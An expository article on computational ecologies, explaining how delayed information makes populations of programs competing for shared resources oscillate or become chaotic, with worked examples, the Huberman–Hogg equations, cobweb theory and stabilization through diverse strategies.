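# Oscillation, chaos and instability in computational ecologies with delayed information

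## Shared resources, delayed reports and the idea of a computational ecology

A computational ecology (or computational ecosystem) is a population of programs that compete, and sometimes cooperate, over shared computing resources such as processors, printers, storage or network links. Each program decides for itself which resource to use. The idea dates from the late 1980s, when networks of workstations were taking over work that a single large computer used to do. It comes mostly from the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (Xerox PARC), where Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg studied how such a population behaves as a whole. *The Behavior of Computational Ecologies* (Huberman and Hogg, 1988) models the population with an equation for the share of programs using each resource. In this model, the population can overshoot, oscillate and even become chaotic although every program makes a reasonable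 choice. The chapter appeared in *The Ecology of Computation*, a collection edited by Huberman (1988) that applied ideas from ecology, game theory, markets and evolutionary biology to computer networks.

### Programs that choose for themselves

In a magazine article also titled *The Ecology of Computation*, Huberman contrasted closed and open systems for running programs. In a closed system, one scheduler has complete information about the state of the machine and determines what runs where. In an open system, no component has complete information, so each program selects a machine using whatever information has reached it, some of which is out of date or inconsistent.

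Central scheduling becomes impractical in large systems. In *Spawn*, which describes a working market for idle workstation time, Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) point out that the facts a central controller would need are spread across many machines and change quickly, so it cannot gather them all in time to plan in detail. Local control also copes better with breakdowns and sudden changes, but it leaves nobody overseeing the system as a whole.

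Programs in such a system start, finish and reconsider their decisions asynchronously, with no common clock. They usually also face resource contention, which means that a resource is worth less to each user the more users it has. For example, a processor that divides its time equally among ten jobs gives each a tenth of its speed. In *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, Youssefmir and Huberman also allow for cooperative resources, whose value to each user rises as others join.

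Information about shared resources arrives late and is inexact. A machine may report its load only occasionally, the report takes time to cross the network, and a queue of five jobs could mean a wait of five seconds or five hours. *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) notes that extra communication can reduce the age of information to no lower than the network's minimum transmission time, and that the agents must spend effort processing what they receive.

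In *Comparative Ecology* (1988), Miller and Drexler reserve the word "ecosystem" for entities that respond to one another, which excludes a population that adapts only to fixed outside conditions such as climate. Programs sharing a network form an ecosystem in this sense because each job that joins a server changes that server's value to the others. Miller and Drexler also argue that whether anyone can be confident in the stability of a system with so many feedback loops depends on the nature of the feedback.

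Hogg (1995) showed in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* that even programs designed to serve a single overall goal can face public-goods problems, in which everyone benefits from a common good whether or not they contribute. Hogg also showed that limited information alone can produce these problems.

The comparison with an economy is at least as close, and Huberman and Hogg (1995) developed it in *Distributed Computation as an Economic System*. Waldspurger and colleagues warned against taking the comparison too literally. People differ enormously in their opinions and in how they decide, which may stabilize human markets, while a network may be full of near-identical programs. Programs can also decide orders of magnitude faster than people.

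### One hundred jobs and two servers

To see the effect of delayed information, suppose 100 jobs share two equal servers, with 60 starting on the first. Every round, a report lists how many jobs each server has, and a tenth of the jobs on the server it shows as busier move to the other. Jobs can be fractional, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

If the report is current, six jobs leave the first server in the first round and about five in the second, which brings it down to 49. The second server is now slightly busier, so about five jobs come back. From then on the first server holds between roughly 47 and 54 jobs. The number never quite settles, because the rule moves a full tenth even when the imbalance is a single job, but the swings are small.

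Now suppose that the report is five rounds old, and that the first server had 60 jobs in every round before the start. After two rounds it again has 49, and jobs should stop leaving. But the reports still describe the situation before any job moved, so jobs keep leaving for another five rounds, until only 29 remain. Once the reports reflect these departures, jobs start to return, again for too long. The first server reaches 72 jobs in round 16, drops to 28 in round 25, and repeats the pattern every 18 rounds, so the initial imbalance of ten jobs has grown to 22.

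The table gives the rounded number of jobs on the first server for these two cases and for a gentler rule. Under the gentler rule, the number of jobs that move is a tenth of the reported *difference* between the servers, so two jobs move in the first round.

| Round | Current report, a tenth of the busier server's jobs move | Report five rounds old, same rule | Report five rounds old, gentler rule |
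|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 49 | 49 | 56 |
| 7 | 53 | 29 | 46 |
| 11 | 53 | 53 | 44 |
| 16 | 48 | 72 | 48 |
| 25 | 53 | 28 | 53 |
| 34 | 47 | 72 | 48 |

In the middle case, each job reads its report correctly and leaves the server shown as busier. This would be sensible if the report were current and the other jobs stayed put, but all the jobs have the same old report and react to it in the same way. Herding occurs when many agents make the same choice at once because they respond alike to the same signal. The jobs don't need to imitate or even detect each other for this to happen.

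If each server can run 50 jobs at a time, then over a full cycle an average of about 12 of the 100 places are empty in each round, while the same number of jobs wait at the other server. With a current report, the average is fewer than three. This switching back and forth, which leaves capacity idle even though jobs are waiting, is called thrashing. In *Efficiency through disinformation*, Metzler, Klein and Bar-Yam analyze a similar system, in which clients use old queue lengths to pick whichever of two servers seems to offer the shorter wait. The load oscillates there too, which they take as a sign that the servers are working below their potential.

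### Oscillation, chaos and noise

In the last column of the table, the first server also overshoots, but by less each time. It falls to 44, climbs to about 53, falls back to 48 and so on towards 50, which is a damped oscillation. The middle column shows a limit cycle, a repeating oscillation that neither dies out nor grows. The delay is the same in both columns, so the different outcomes come from how strongly the jobs react. Even under the gentler rule, the swings grow if the jobs move more than about 14 percent of the reported difference each round. With a current report, the same rule would settle at any percentage below 100.

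Chaos, which is often confused with disorder, is another possibility. A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but it never repeats, and tiny initial differences grow until prediction fails. The two-server limit cycle is not chaotic. If one run starts with 60 jobs on the first server and another with 61, the gap between them shrinks by a tenth every round, and anyone who has watched one cycle can forecast the next. In a chaotic system, the two runs would drift apart until knowing one didn't help predict the other.

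Random noise comes instead from chance in the individual decisions. If a hundred jobs each toss a coin to pick a server, the share on the first will typically differ from one half by about five percentage points. With ten thousand jobs, the difference is about half a point. Youssefmir and Huberman rely on this averaging when they drop chance fluctuations from the equation for a very large population. Herding does not average out, so even with a million jobs following the rule in the middle column, the share would still swing between 28 and 72 percent. Chaos and noise can look much the same on a chart of server load, and enlarging the population is one way to tell them apart.

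*Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* classifies the behavior of the 1988 model as stable, oscillatory (damped or persistent) or chaotic.

### Equilibrium, and whether anyone gets there

An equilibrium is an allocation that no agent has a reason to leave. The usual version in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. With two equal servers and a hundred jobs, the equilibrium is fifty jobs on each. Youssefmir and Huberman find that agents with perfect and immediate information converge on an equilibrium where both resources give the same payoff.

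A fixed point is an allocation that, once reached, the agents' choices maintain on average. It need not be the best allocation. Youssefmir and Huberman note that when agents misjudge what resources are worth, the fixed point shifts away from the best allocation and towards an even split, whatever the merits of the two resources.

Agents may never reach an equilibrium even if one exists. Fifty-fifty is an equilibrium in every column of the table. Delay does not change this, because if both servers had held fifty jobs for the past several rounds, no report would show a busier server and no job would move. Yet in the middle column the population passes close to fifty twice in every cycle without settling there. Even a proof that the equilibrium exists and is unique and efficient does not show that agents will reach it. An argument that they will must also specify how they adjust, how fast, and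 on what information.

### A price as a late report

Economists had described the same gap in farming decades earlier. Ezekiel (1938), in *The Cobweb Theorem*, set out a theory that Henry Schultz, Jan Tinbergen and Umberto Ricci had each published in 1930. In this theory, farmers decide how much to plant by assuming that last year's price will last. After the harvest, the price settles at the level where buyers will take the whole crop. A high price therefore leads to heavy planting, a glut and a low price, which leads to light planting and a high price again. On a supply and demand diagram, the path of prices and quantities winds around the point where the two curves cross, like a cobweb.

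The arithmetic takes one line. Let *s* be the extra tonnes that farmers supply for each extra dollar in last year's price, and *d* the tonnes that buyers give up for each extra dollar in this year's. Then

this year's gap from the equilibrium price = −(*s*/*d*) × last year's gap.

Suppose *s* = 8, *d* = 10 and the price starts $5 too high. The next year farmers bring 40 tonnes too many, and the price has to fall to $4 below equilibrium to clear them. The year after that, the price is $3.20 too high, and the swings continue to shrink. If *s* = 10 and *d* = 8, the swings grow from $5 to $6.25 to $7.81, and if *s* and *d* are equal, the swings stay the same size. These are Ezekiel's convergent, divergent and continuous cases.

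The American economist Henry Moore estimated supply and demand for potatoes, with supply depending on the previous year's price, and believed he had described a market returning to balance. One of the first applications of cobweb theory showed that his estimates implied the opposite. Poitras (2023), in *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*, a history of the theory, reproduces a later restatement of the estimates in which *s* is 0.801 and *d* is 0.702, so each gap is 1.14 times the one before. Ricci concluded in 1930 that the equilibrium, "once broken, is lost forever."

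The price here plays the same role as the server report. It summarizes how crowded a crop was when earlier decisions took effect, and everyone reads it and responds in the same direction. Unlike a program reading a delayed report, a farmer may know today's price exactly and at once, but that price is out of date by the time the crop has grown, a season later. Faster news therefore does not solve the problem when the response itself is slow. A program that commits to a long run on a machine because processor time is cheap now is in much the same position as the farmer.

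Poitras traces a long line of objections to the cobweb as a description of actual farmers. Ronald Coase and Ronald Fowler studied British pig farming in 1935 and found that breeders tended to respond at once to changes in profit, without the lag the theory requires. Others pointed out that merchants can store a glut and sell it later, and that producers in the divergent case would lose more than they earned and could not carry on. Ezekiel himself confined the theory to goods that meet its special assumptions.

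The most damaging objection to the cobweb model is that farmers whose forecasts fail every year have good reason to change them. In 1958 Marc Nerlove assumed that farmers move their expected price only part of the way towards the latest price. With Moore's potato figures, moving it halfway would shrink each year's gap from equilibrium to about 7 percent of the previous one. But Nerlove's estimates for American crops implied stability for cotton and corn and instability for wheat. In 1961 John Muth assumed that producers' forecasts are consistent with how the market works, which rules out the instability. The cobweb model is best read as showing that a competitive market with an equilibrium can still be unstable when people act on old prices. It cannot produce chaos because its supply and demand curves are straight lines, but later versions with curved ones can.

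### What different kinds of evidence can show

The evidence on whether real populations of programs behave like the hundred jobs is uneven. Equations such as those of Huberman and Hogg show what follows from stated assumptions, including how much delay a population can tolerate, but they cannot show that any actual network meets those assumptions. Simulations test whether the results hold when the number of agents is finite and chance plays a part. Research on load balancing adds jobs that arrive, wait and finish, which the two-server example leaves out. Working markets such as Spawn run on real machines and so include complications that models omit, but only at the scale of one laboratory's network. Experiments with language-model agents (programs that use a large language model to make decisions) can reveal how a current kind of software responds to stale or shared signals, though in settings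 much simpler than a market. Records from electronic exchanges cover fast trading with real money, but delay is only one of many causes of what happens there, and nobody can rerun a trading day without delay to isolate its effect.

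## The Huberman–Hogg model: how delay produces oscillation and chaos

The rule that made the hundred jobs swing between two servers is a special case of the model Huberman and Hogg published in 1988. Their agents also respond to old reports, but they compare what the resources are worth, make mistakes, and reconsider at random moments instead of in rounds. With two resources, a single equation describes the whole population and shows how much delay it can tolerate.

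### From payoffs to an equation

Let *f* be the share of agents using resource 1, so that 1 − *f* use resource 2. Each user of resource 1 receives a payoff G₁(*f*), and each user of resource 2 receives G₂(1 − *f*). A payoff can represent processing speed, short waiting time or any other benefit to the agent. When agents contend for a resource, its payoff falls as the share of agents using it rises.

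Agents do not know the payoffs exactly. In the version that Youssefmir and Huberman set out, an agent's estimate of each payoff is the true value plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the payoff uncertainty. The agent picks the resource with the higher estimate. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the estimates has standard deviation √2 σ, so the probability that an agent prefers resource 1 is

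ρ(*f*) = ½ [1 + erf((G₁(*f*) − G₂(1 − *f*)) / 2σ)].

Here erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that converts a distance into a probability under the normal distribution. If the payoffs are equal, half the agents prefer each resource. If resource 1's payoff is higher by σ, about 76 percent prefer it, and if it is higher by 2σ, about 92 percent do.

Agents reconsider at an average rate α, the revision rate. During a short time Δ*t*, a fraction αΔ*t* of the population reconsiders. A share *f* of these agents were using resource 1, and a share ρ of them now choose it, so *f* changes by αΔ*t*(ρ − *f*). Dividing by Δ*t* gives the equation of the model:

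d*f*/d*t* = −α(*f* − ρ(*f*)).

The share using resource 1 therefore moves towards the share preferring it, and it stops when the two are equal, which is the fixed point. To add an information delay τ, the model evaluates the payoffs at the usage of τ time units ago:

d*f*/d*t* = −α[*f*(*t*) − ρ(*f*(*t* − τ))].

As with the two servers, the delay affects whether the population reaches the fixed point, not where that point lies.

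If σ is zero, every agent that reconsiders chooses the resource with the better reported payoff, so ρ jumps between 0 and 1. With two equal servers and α = 0.1 per round, a tenth of the jobs on the server reported as busier switch to the other server each round. This is the harsher of the two rules for the hundred jobs.

### When delay makes the fixed point unstable

Suppose that a small disturbance *x* pushes the share away from the fixed point. What happens next depends on the feedback gain β, which is the slope of ρ at the fixed point with its sign reversed. If β is 3, one extra percentage point of agents on resource 1 reduces the share preferring it by three points. For small disturbances, the equation becomes

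d*x*/d*t* = −α*x*(*t*) − αβ*x*(*t* − τ).

The first term always pulls the population back toward the fixed point, because agents on the crowded resource together reconsider more often than those on the other. The second term depends on where the population was a time τ ago. If the population has crossed the fixed point since then, this term pushes it further away.

When β is below 1, the fixed point is stable at every delay. A deviation of one point can sustain a later deviation of at most β points, so a disturbance shrinks each time it recurs. When β is above 1, the disturbance can grow, depending on the timing of its delayed effects.

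The threshold is the delay at which an oscillation neither grows nor fades. Inserting a wave of constant size and angular frequency ω into the equation gives two conditions:

1 + β cos(ωτ) = 0 and ω = αβ sin(ωτ).

The first condition means that ωτ = arccos(−1/β). It also fixes the sine, so the second becomes ω = α√(β² − 1). Dividing one result by the other gives the critical delay:

τ_c = arccos(−1/β) / (α√(β² − 1)).

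Small disturbances fade at shorter delays and grow at longer ones. Nishiguchi (2021), in *Stability region and critical delay*, proves a theorem for a broader family of equations that includes this one. The theorem confirms that the fixed point is stable at every delay when β is exactly 1, and that increasing the delay beyond the critical value never restores stability.

The calculation also gives the period of the first oscillations, which is between two and four times the delay because ωτ lies between a quarter turn and a half turn. An operator who sees load oscillating with a period of one minute might therefore suspect that the cause is reports that are 15 to 30 seconds old.

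The gentler rule for the hundred jobs lacks the first term because the number of jobs that move depends only on the old report. Without that term, a long enough delay destabilizes even a weak reaction. Agents in the Huberman–Hogg model can avoid this instability because each agent that reconsiders makes a fresh choice, and if that choice is uncertain enough, the old report has less influence on it.

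### Faster decisions with the same reports

The revision rate and the delay affect stability only through their product, ατ, which is the average number of times an agent reconsiders during a delay of τ. Measuring time in units of 1/α, the average interval between revisions, removes α from the equation. Likewise, in Nishiguchi's formula, making both terms of the equation *s* times as strong divides the critical delay by *s*.

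If β is 3.4, the critical value of ατ is about 0.57. Agents that reconsider every ten seconds on average can then tolerate reports up to 5.7 seconds old. If a software update makes them reconsider every second, the limit drops to 0.57 seconds. Reports three seconds old, which were harmless before the update, now cause oscillations, even though the network is as fast as before and the agents estimate payoffs just as well. Reconsidering more often helps a population track changing conditions only if the reporting delay also shrinks.

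In *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information*, Edward Billard simulated players that gradually adjust the probabilities of their choices. The size of each adjustment corresponds to the revision rate in the Huberman–Hogg model, and its product with the delay matters in a similar way. Billard compared two cases in which the adjustment size and the delay each differed by a factor of ten but their product was the same. The equation gave the same oscillation for both, although the simulated players overshot it more when their adjustments were large.

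When agents revise their choices simultaneously, the system can become unstable even without a reporting delay. *Analysis of the Effect of Information Uncertainty on Agents in an Extended Hogg–Huberman Model* (Shibata, Sakawa and colleagues, 2005; title translated from Japanese) uses a version in which a fraction α of the agents reconsider together at each step. Without a reporting delay, this version's fixed point is stable only if α(1 + β) < 2. If β is 3.4, the population overshoots by growing amounts once more than about 45 percent of the agents reconsider in the same step. In the original model, the same agents would settle at any revision rate if their information were current, because each would see the effects of earlier moves.

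### A worked example

A standard example in this literature uses the payoffs

G₁ = 4 + 7*f* − 5.333*f*² and G₂ = 7 − 3*f*₂,

where *f*₂ = 1 − *f* is the share on resource 2, and sets α = 1. Resource 2 has ordinary contention, with a payoff that falls from 7 when it is almost empty to 4 when everyone uses it. Resource 1 rewards cooperation at first. Its payoff rises from 4 to about 6.3 as its share of the agents approaches two thirds, and then falls to about 5.7.

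Both resources have a payoff of 6.25 when 75 percent of the agents use resource 1. Shibata and colleagues note that, for these payoffs, the split that suits individual agents also gives the group its highest total payoff. Any other split therefore lowers the average payoff, so the losses from misjudgment and oscillation can be compared.

The values in the table are new calculations from the published payoffs, not results taken from the papers.

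| Payoff uncertainty σ | Share on resource 1 at the fixed point | Feedback gain β | Critical delay | Average payoff at the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 8.8 | 0.19 | 6.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 3.4 | 0.57 | 6.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 6.20 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.70 | None, stable at every delay | 6.13 |

More accurate agents come closer to the ideal split, but they start to oscillate at shorter delays. When σ is small, even a slight change in the payoffs sways most of the agents that reconsider, so β is large. As σ approaches zero, the critical delay does too, so agents who make no errors in judging an old report oscillate however short the delay is. When σ is above about 0.75, β is below 1 and the fixed point is stable at every delay.

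Uncertainty therefore makes the system more stable but misallocates some agents. At σ = 1, errors lower the share of agents using resource 1 to 13 percentage points below the ideal. This lowers the average payoff by only 2 percent, because the payoff changes little near its maximum.

Oscillation can lower the average payoff more than uncertainty does. Solving the equation numerically for σ = 0.25 and a delay of 1 gives a limit cycle in which the share on resource 1 swings between about 43 and 84 percent. The average payoff over the cycle is about 6.07, less than the 6.13 that the uncertain agents earn. At a delay of 2, the share swings between about 18 and 91 percent and the average payoff falls to about 5.75. At a delay of 0.5, however, the better-informed population is stable and earns more than the uncertain one, so the benefit of accuracy depends on how old the information is.

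Metzler and colleagues find a related trade-off in their two-server model. Having servers deliberately misreport their state reduces the oscillations, but it increases random fluctuations and makes the system slower to adapt. Noise has a similar drawback in the Huberman–Hogg model, because agents with a large σ would be less likely to notice if resource 1 suddenly became much better.

Published values of σ are not always comparable. Youssefmir and Huberman divide the payoff difference by 2σ, which amounts to an error of size σ in each payoff. Shibata and colleagues divide it by √2 σ, which amounts to a single error of size σ in the difference. Under Shibata's convention, σ = 0.25 would give a critical delay of about 0.37 in the example, not 0.57.

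Shibata and colleagues also tested whether agents would earn more if they took their effect on others into account. They changed the payoffs so that the group would earn most with 92 percent of agents on resource 1, while self-interested agents would settle at 67 percent. In the simulation, most agents reconsidered at every step, using information one step old. The agents that considered others had a better fixed point, but they reacted more strongly and swung more widely around it, so they earned less in total over 500 steps than the self-interested agents.

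### From limit cycles to chaos

The critical delay marks where oscillations begin but does not indicate how large or complicated they become. In the example with σ = 0.25, disturbances fade when the delay is below 0.57. Just above that value, a limit cycle appears with a period of about 1.9 time units. The period rises to about 3.2 at a delay of 1 and about 5.6 at a delay of 2. The swings are bounded because the share preferring a resource must stay between 0 and 1.

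As the delay lengthens, additional oscillations around the fixed point start to grow. *Universal bifurcation scenarios in delay-differential equations with one delay* (2023) gives a formula for the delays at which this happens, and in the example the next two are about 2.5 and 4.4. At a delay of 5, a small disturbance can therefore set off three growing oscillations with different frequencies. Once they are large, they interact, and the equation for small disturbances no longer describes them.

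Delay and strong reactions are not enough to produce chaos. Kiss and Röst (2017), in *Controlling Mackey-Glass chaos*, discuss equations with the same form as this model, in which a quantity decays at a steady rate and receives an input that depends on its past value. They cite a theorem by John Mallet-Paret and George Sell that rules out chaos when the input always falls, or always rises, as the past value increases. Every bounded solution then approaches either a constant level or a repeating cycle.

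The theorem implies that the Huberman–Hogg model with two resources and a single delay cannot become chaotic if both resources have pure contention, because the share of agents preferring resource 1 then always falls as that resource becomes more crowded. The population can still oscillate violently. For chaos, the share must rise with crowding in one range and fall in another, as it does in the standard example because resource 1 rewards cooperation at low use.

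In that example, with σ = 0.25, half of the agents prefer resource 1 when it is empty, because both resources then have a payoff of 4. The share preferring it rises to 98 percent when 37.5 percent of agents use it, falls to half at 75 percent and is close to zero when all of them do. Agents are therefore slow to return to resource 1 after most have left it. Once enough have returned, almost all agents prefer it, and it becomes crowded again.

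This hump matters only if the population reaches its rising side. At a delay of 1, the share on resource 1 never falls below about 43 percent, so the motion stays on the falling side and the theorem still rules out chaos. At a delay of 2, the share drops well below 37.5 percent and the theorem no longer applies, though the swings in the numerical solution still look regular. Youssefmir and Huberman describe the motion as "quite chaotic" at the start of a run in which 99 percent of agents use information five time units old, a delay almost nine times the critical value.

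The evidence for chaos in such equations comes largely from numerical work. The best-studied case is the Mackey–Glass equation, which Michael Mackey and Leon Glass proposed in 1977 to model how the body controls its blood cells. It also combines steady decay with a delayed, hump-shaped response. According to *Bistability, Bifurcations and Chaos in the Mackey-Glass Equation* (2022), simulations had shown chaos in the equation for decades, but nobody had yet proved it without numerical methods. Kiss and Röst note that mathematicians have proved chaos for a special class of related equations.

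*The impact on mathematics of the paper Oscillation and chaos in physiological control systems* (2020) describes how Mackey and Glass's results led mathematicians to look for period doubling in delay equations. In period doubling, a cycle that repeated after every swing begins to repeat only after two swings, then four, then eight, and eventually not at all.

### What the 1989 simulations confirmed

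The equation treats the population as a smooth quantity, whereas a real population consists of individual programs. Jeffrey Kephart, Hogg and Huberman tested this simplification in *Dynamics of Computational Ecosystems* (1989) by simulating separate agents that make their own choices. According to Billard's summary of their work, the simulations agreed with the equation.

Billard, citing Kephart and colleagues, explains that once the population oscillates, it is usually impossible to average several runs. A single run may have roughly the predicted amplitude and frequency, but chance shifts the timing of its peaks. After a while, one run is at a peak while another is in a trough, and the average is nearly flat even though every run is still oscillating. Researchers therefore have to compare each run with the theory before combining the results. Monitoring software that averages load over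 many separate clusters could hide oscillations in the same way.

Individual choices also add noise in the stable range. The equation predicted oscillations that die away, but the players in Billard's simulations kept fluctuating because of chance disturbances. Youssefmir and Huberman also see small fluctuations around the fixed point among 5,000 agents and attribute them to the randomness of individual decisions.

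The size of these fluctuations depends on the feedback gain and the number of agents. With current information, the standard deviation of the share on resource 1 is approximately √[*f*(1 − *f*) / (*N*(1 + β))], where *N* is the number of agents. For the example with σ = 0.25, this gives about 2.2 percentage points for 100 agents, compared with about 4.6 without feedback. A high gain therefore reduces fluctuations when information is current, because agents quickly correct each other's random moves, but it destabilizes the population when information is delayed.

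The agreement supports the averaging behind the equation, but it is not evidence for the assumptions about how programs choose, because the simulated agents were built to follow those assumptions.

### Poor allocations that persist

A population can also fail by settling into a poor allocation. In *Persistence of Nonoptimal Strategies* (1989), H. A. Ceccatto and Huberman showed that such an allocation can last for a very long time when agents sharing a resource gain from cooperation as well as lose from contention. Such a system can have more than one stable fixed point, and the agents may be at one of the worse ones.

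For example, suppose that resource 1 gives each user a payoff of 5*f* and resource 2 gives 4*f*₂, so that both become more valuable as more agents use them, as a shared data format might. Each agent receives 5 if everyone uses resource 1 and 4 if everyone uses resource 2. With σ = 1, both arrangements are almost exactly fixed points. A population that starts with more than about 41 percent of its agents on resource 1 ends up on resource 1, and one that starts with less ends up on resource 2.

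When the population is stuck on resource 2, an agent that moved alone to resource 1 would earn almost nothing, because hardly any others would be there. Only about one in 400 agents that reconsider chooses resource 1 by mistake, and it usually switches back the next time it reconsiders. The population can escape only if enough agents make this mistake at about the same time to raise the share on resource 1 above 41 percent.

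With ten agents this takes a few simultaneous errors, but with a thousand it takes hundreds. The average wait for this to happen grows roughly exponentially with the number of agents, so a large population may never escape in practice. If it does cross the threshold, the change is quick, because each agent that switches to resource 1 makes it more attractive to the rest.

Neither late information nor overreaction causes this problem. Both fixed points would be stable at any delay, and agents with fresher reports would still see good reason to stay. The load would also look steady, so an operator who watched only for oscillations would find nothing wrong. More uncertainty could help here too, because frequent errors make an escape more likely, and enough of them would leave only one fixed point.

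### What the model assumes

The equation describes a very large population in which the agents' errors and the times at which they reconsider are independent, and this independence matters at least as much as the population's size. A σ of 1 stabilizes the example because agents err in different directions, so a small change in payoffs changes the choices of only a few. If they all used the same faulty estimate, every agent that reconsidered at a given moment would make the same choice, as though σ were zero. This could easily happen with copies of one program that read the same load report.

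The model also assumes that agents lose no work or time when they switch resources, and that they reconsider at the same rate whether their current resource is excellent or nearly useless. If switching did lose work or time, agents would make fewer moves for small gains and so react less to minor imbalances, but every large swing would waste more of both.

All agents in the basic model have the same delay, so they respond to the same past event at the same time. Mixed delays would spread the response out, and Hogg and Huberman later used this effect in a scheme that lets agents switch strategies. Agents in the basic model also treat old reports as current and do not forecast, even after the load has risen and fallen on the same schedule many times.

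## Stabilizing the system with diverse strategies and rewards

In the basic model, all agents act on reports of the same age, so they overshoot together. In *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991), Hogg and Huberman let agents use information in different ways, and approaches that earned more gained followers from the others. This reward mechanism made a nearly uniform population diverse, and the system went from chaotic motion to a stable fixed point.

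### Choosing a resource and choosing a strategy

A strategy is a way of using information about resources to choose one. The simplest strategies differ only in the age of their data, so an agent with strategy *s* acts on resource use as it was τ_s time units ago. Each agent still reconsiders its resource at random times, at rate α. It now also reconsiders its strategy, at separate random times, at the strategy switching rate γ.

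If *p*_s is the share of agents using strategy *s*, the share *f* on resource 1 follows the equation

d*f*/d*t* = −α[*f*(*t*) − Σ_s *p*_s ρ(*f*(*t* − τ_s))].

The sum runs over all strategies and gives the share of agents that would choose resource 1 if everyone reconsidered now. With a single strategy, the equation reduces to that of the basic model.

An agent that reconsiders its strategy picks strategy *s* with probability η_s, the fraction of the population's total payoff that users of that strategy currently earn. The strategy mix therefore changes according to

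d*p*_s/d*t* = −γ(*p*_s − η_s).

Suppose that a tenth of the agents use a strategy and earn 10 percent more than the average. Together they receive 11 percent of the total payoff, so 11 percent of the agents that reconsider choose their strategy, and its share grows. More generally, if *A*_s is the relative advantage of strategy *s* (0.1 in this example), then η_s = *p*_s(1 + *A*_s) and

d*p*_s/d*t* = γ*p*_s*A*_s.

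This is a version of the replicator equation, which is used in evolutionary game theory to model populations in which successful strategies multiply. A strategy's share grows or shrinks at a rate equal to γ times its advantage. A strategy without users can never gain any. When all strategies earn the same, the mix stops changing.

Youssefmir and Huberman suggest that programs could identify successful strategies without a central scorekeeper. A program could watch a few others and copy one that is doing well, or it could keep records of how strategies have performed. It would not need to know why a strategy works. However, the equations assume that programs judge strategies by current payoffs, even though their information about resource use is old. A program knows immediately how fast its own job is running, but its information about how other programs are doing may be just as old as its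 information about resource use.

### Why a spread of delays cancels the overshoot

If the load swings back and forth every 12 time units, agents with data 5 units old and agents with data 11 units old see opposite halves of the cycle. When resource 1 looks crowded to the first group, it looks empty to the second, so the first group leaves while the second arrives. If the groups are the same size, their reactions to the swing cancel.

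For a small disturbance *x* around the fixed point, the equation becomes

d*x*/d*t* = −α*x*(*t*) − αβ Σ_s *p*_s *x*(*t* − τ_s).

The sum averages the disturbance over the different ages of data. When the old values have different signs, the average is small, and the population behaves as if its feedback gain β were lower. Youssefmir and Huberman take an equivalent condition from the 1991 paper. A strategy mix is stable if every small disturbance eventually dies away.

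Two different delays are usually too few to stabilize the system. In the standard example with σ = 0.25, β is 3.4. Splitting the agents evenly between delays of 5 and 11 cancels an oscillation with a period of 12 time units. But when the period is about 18, the information reaching the two groups is only a third of a cycle apart. Their combined reaction then has half its full strength, which leaves a gain of 1.7, and the slower oscillation grows. With a broad range of delays, there are fewer periods at which most agents react in step.

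Payoff uncertainty also lowers the gain, but unlike a spread of delays, it moves the fixed point away from the best allocation. The drawback of a spread of delays is that agents with very old data are slow to notice when conditions change.

### From chaos to a steady state

Youssefmir and Huberman illustrate the mechanism with the standard payoffs, σ = 0.25, and α = γ = 1. Agents choose among 100 strategies with delays evenly spaced from 5 to 45 time units. At the start, 99 percent use the shortest delay. The share of agents using resource 1 oscillates chaotically at first, then becomes steady. The population also returns to equilibrium after later disturbances.

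No agent in this run ever gets fresher information than the majority had at the start. The population becomes stable because rewards lead agents to switch to older data. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008) explain why in *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*, where they describe a 1998 version of the scheme by Hogg. If the load repeats regularly, a report that is one full cycle old is a good guide to the present. When the load oscillates with a period of 12 time units, 12-unit-old data is therefore better than 5-unit-old data, and the agents using it earn more. As more agents adopt this strategy, they weaken the oscillation that made it profitable.

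According to *Controlling chaos in distributed systems*, the population reaches the fixed point through a series of bifurcations, or changes in the type of motion, such as from chaos to a repeating cycle. Youssefmir and Huberman's curves come from solving the equations, which leave out chance.

### How much diversity is enough

The 1991 paper also computed the boundaries between stable and unstable mixes and established the minimum diversity a system needs for stability. This minimum depends on the feedback gain and on which delays are available. The following figures are new calculations for the standard example, not published results.

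If agents divide evenly among the 100 delays from 5 to 45, the least stable oscillation has a period of about 52 time units. At that period, the agents' reactions partly cancel, leaving about 26 percent of their full strength. This cuts the gain from 3.4 to about 0.9, which makes the mix narrowly stable. If the longest delay were 35, the remaining gain would be about 1.15 and the fixed point would be unstable. For stability, the longest delay must be at least about 40, or eight times the shortest. Adding more strategies between 5 and 35 would make little difference because stability depends on the range of delays.

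Much less variety is necessary if some agents have current information. Let *c* be their share. In the worst case, all the other agents push the wrong way at the same time, with strength β(1 − *c*). The agents with current information push back with strength β*c*, and the ordinary pull towards the fixed point adds 1. The population is therefore stable, however old the other reports are, whenever

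*c* > (β − 1) / 2β.

For β = 3.4, the required share is about 35 percent. It rises with the gain but never exceeds one half. An operator who cannot send fresh reports to everyone could therefore stabilize the population by sending them to half of the agents, provided those agents respond to the reports as strongly as the others do.

Agents can also average their data over time instead of differing from one another. For small disturbances, a population in which each agent averages its data over ages 5 to 45 behaves just like one that divides evenly among those delays. This may help explain a result in *Stabilizing distributed queuing systems using feedback based on diversity* (Billard, 1997), which tested the Huberman–Hogg theory on resources with queues. The agents were learning automata, simple programs that adjust the probabilities of their choices according to rewards. Suitable parameters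 and rewards controlled the instability, and agents that did not adapt achieved similar results if they looked far enough into the past. *Collective Behavior of Distributed Systems in Manufacturing Environments* (Nasiff-Hadad, Yen and colleagues, 2004) proposes a first-order exponential filter, a running average that gives older data less weight. It also obtains a stable response by averaging the payoffs of each resource over the agents that share it.

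### Bursts in a stable population

The steady state seems less stable when the population is finite. Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 agents with the same payoffs and the same 100 strategies, starting with 80 percent of the agents on the shortest delay. The share of agents using resource 1 mostly stayed near the predicted equilibrium, but occasionally it oscillated widely for a while before settling down again.

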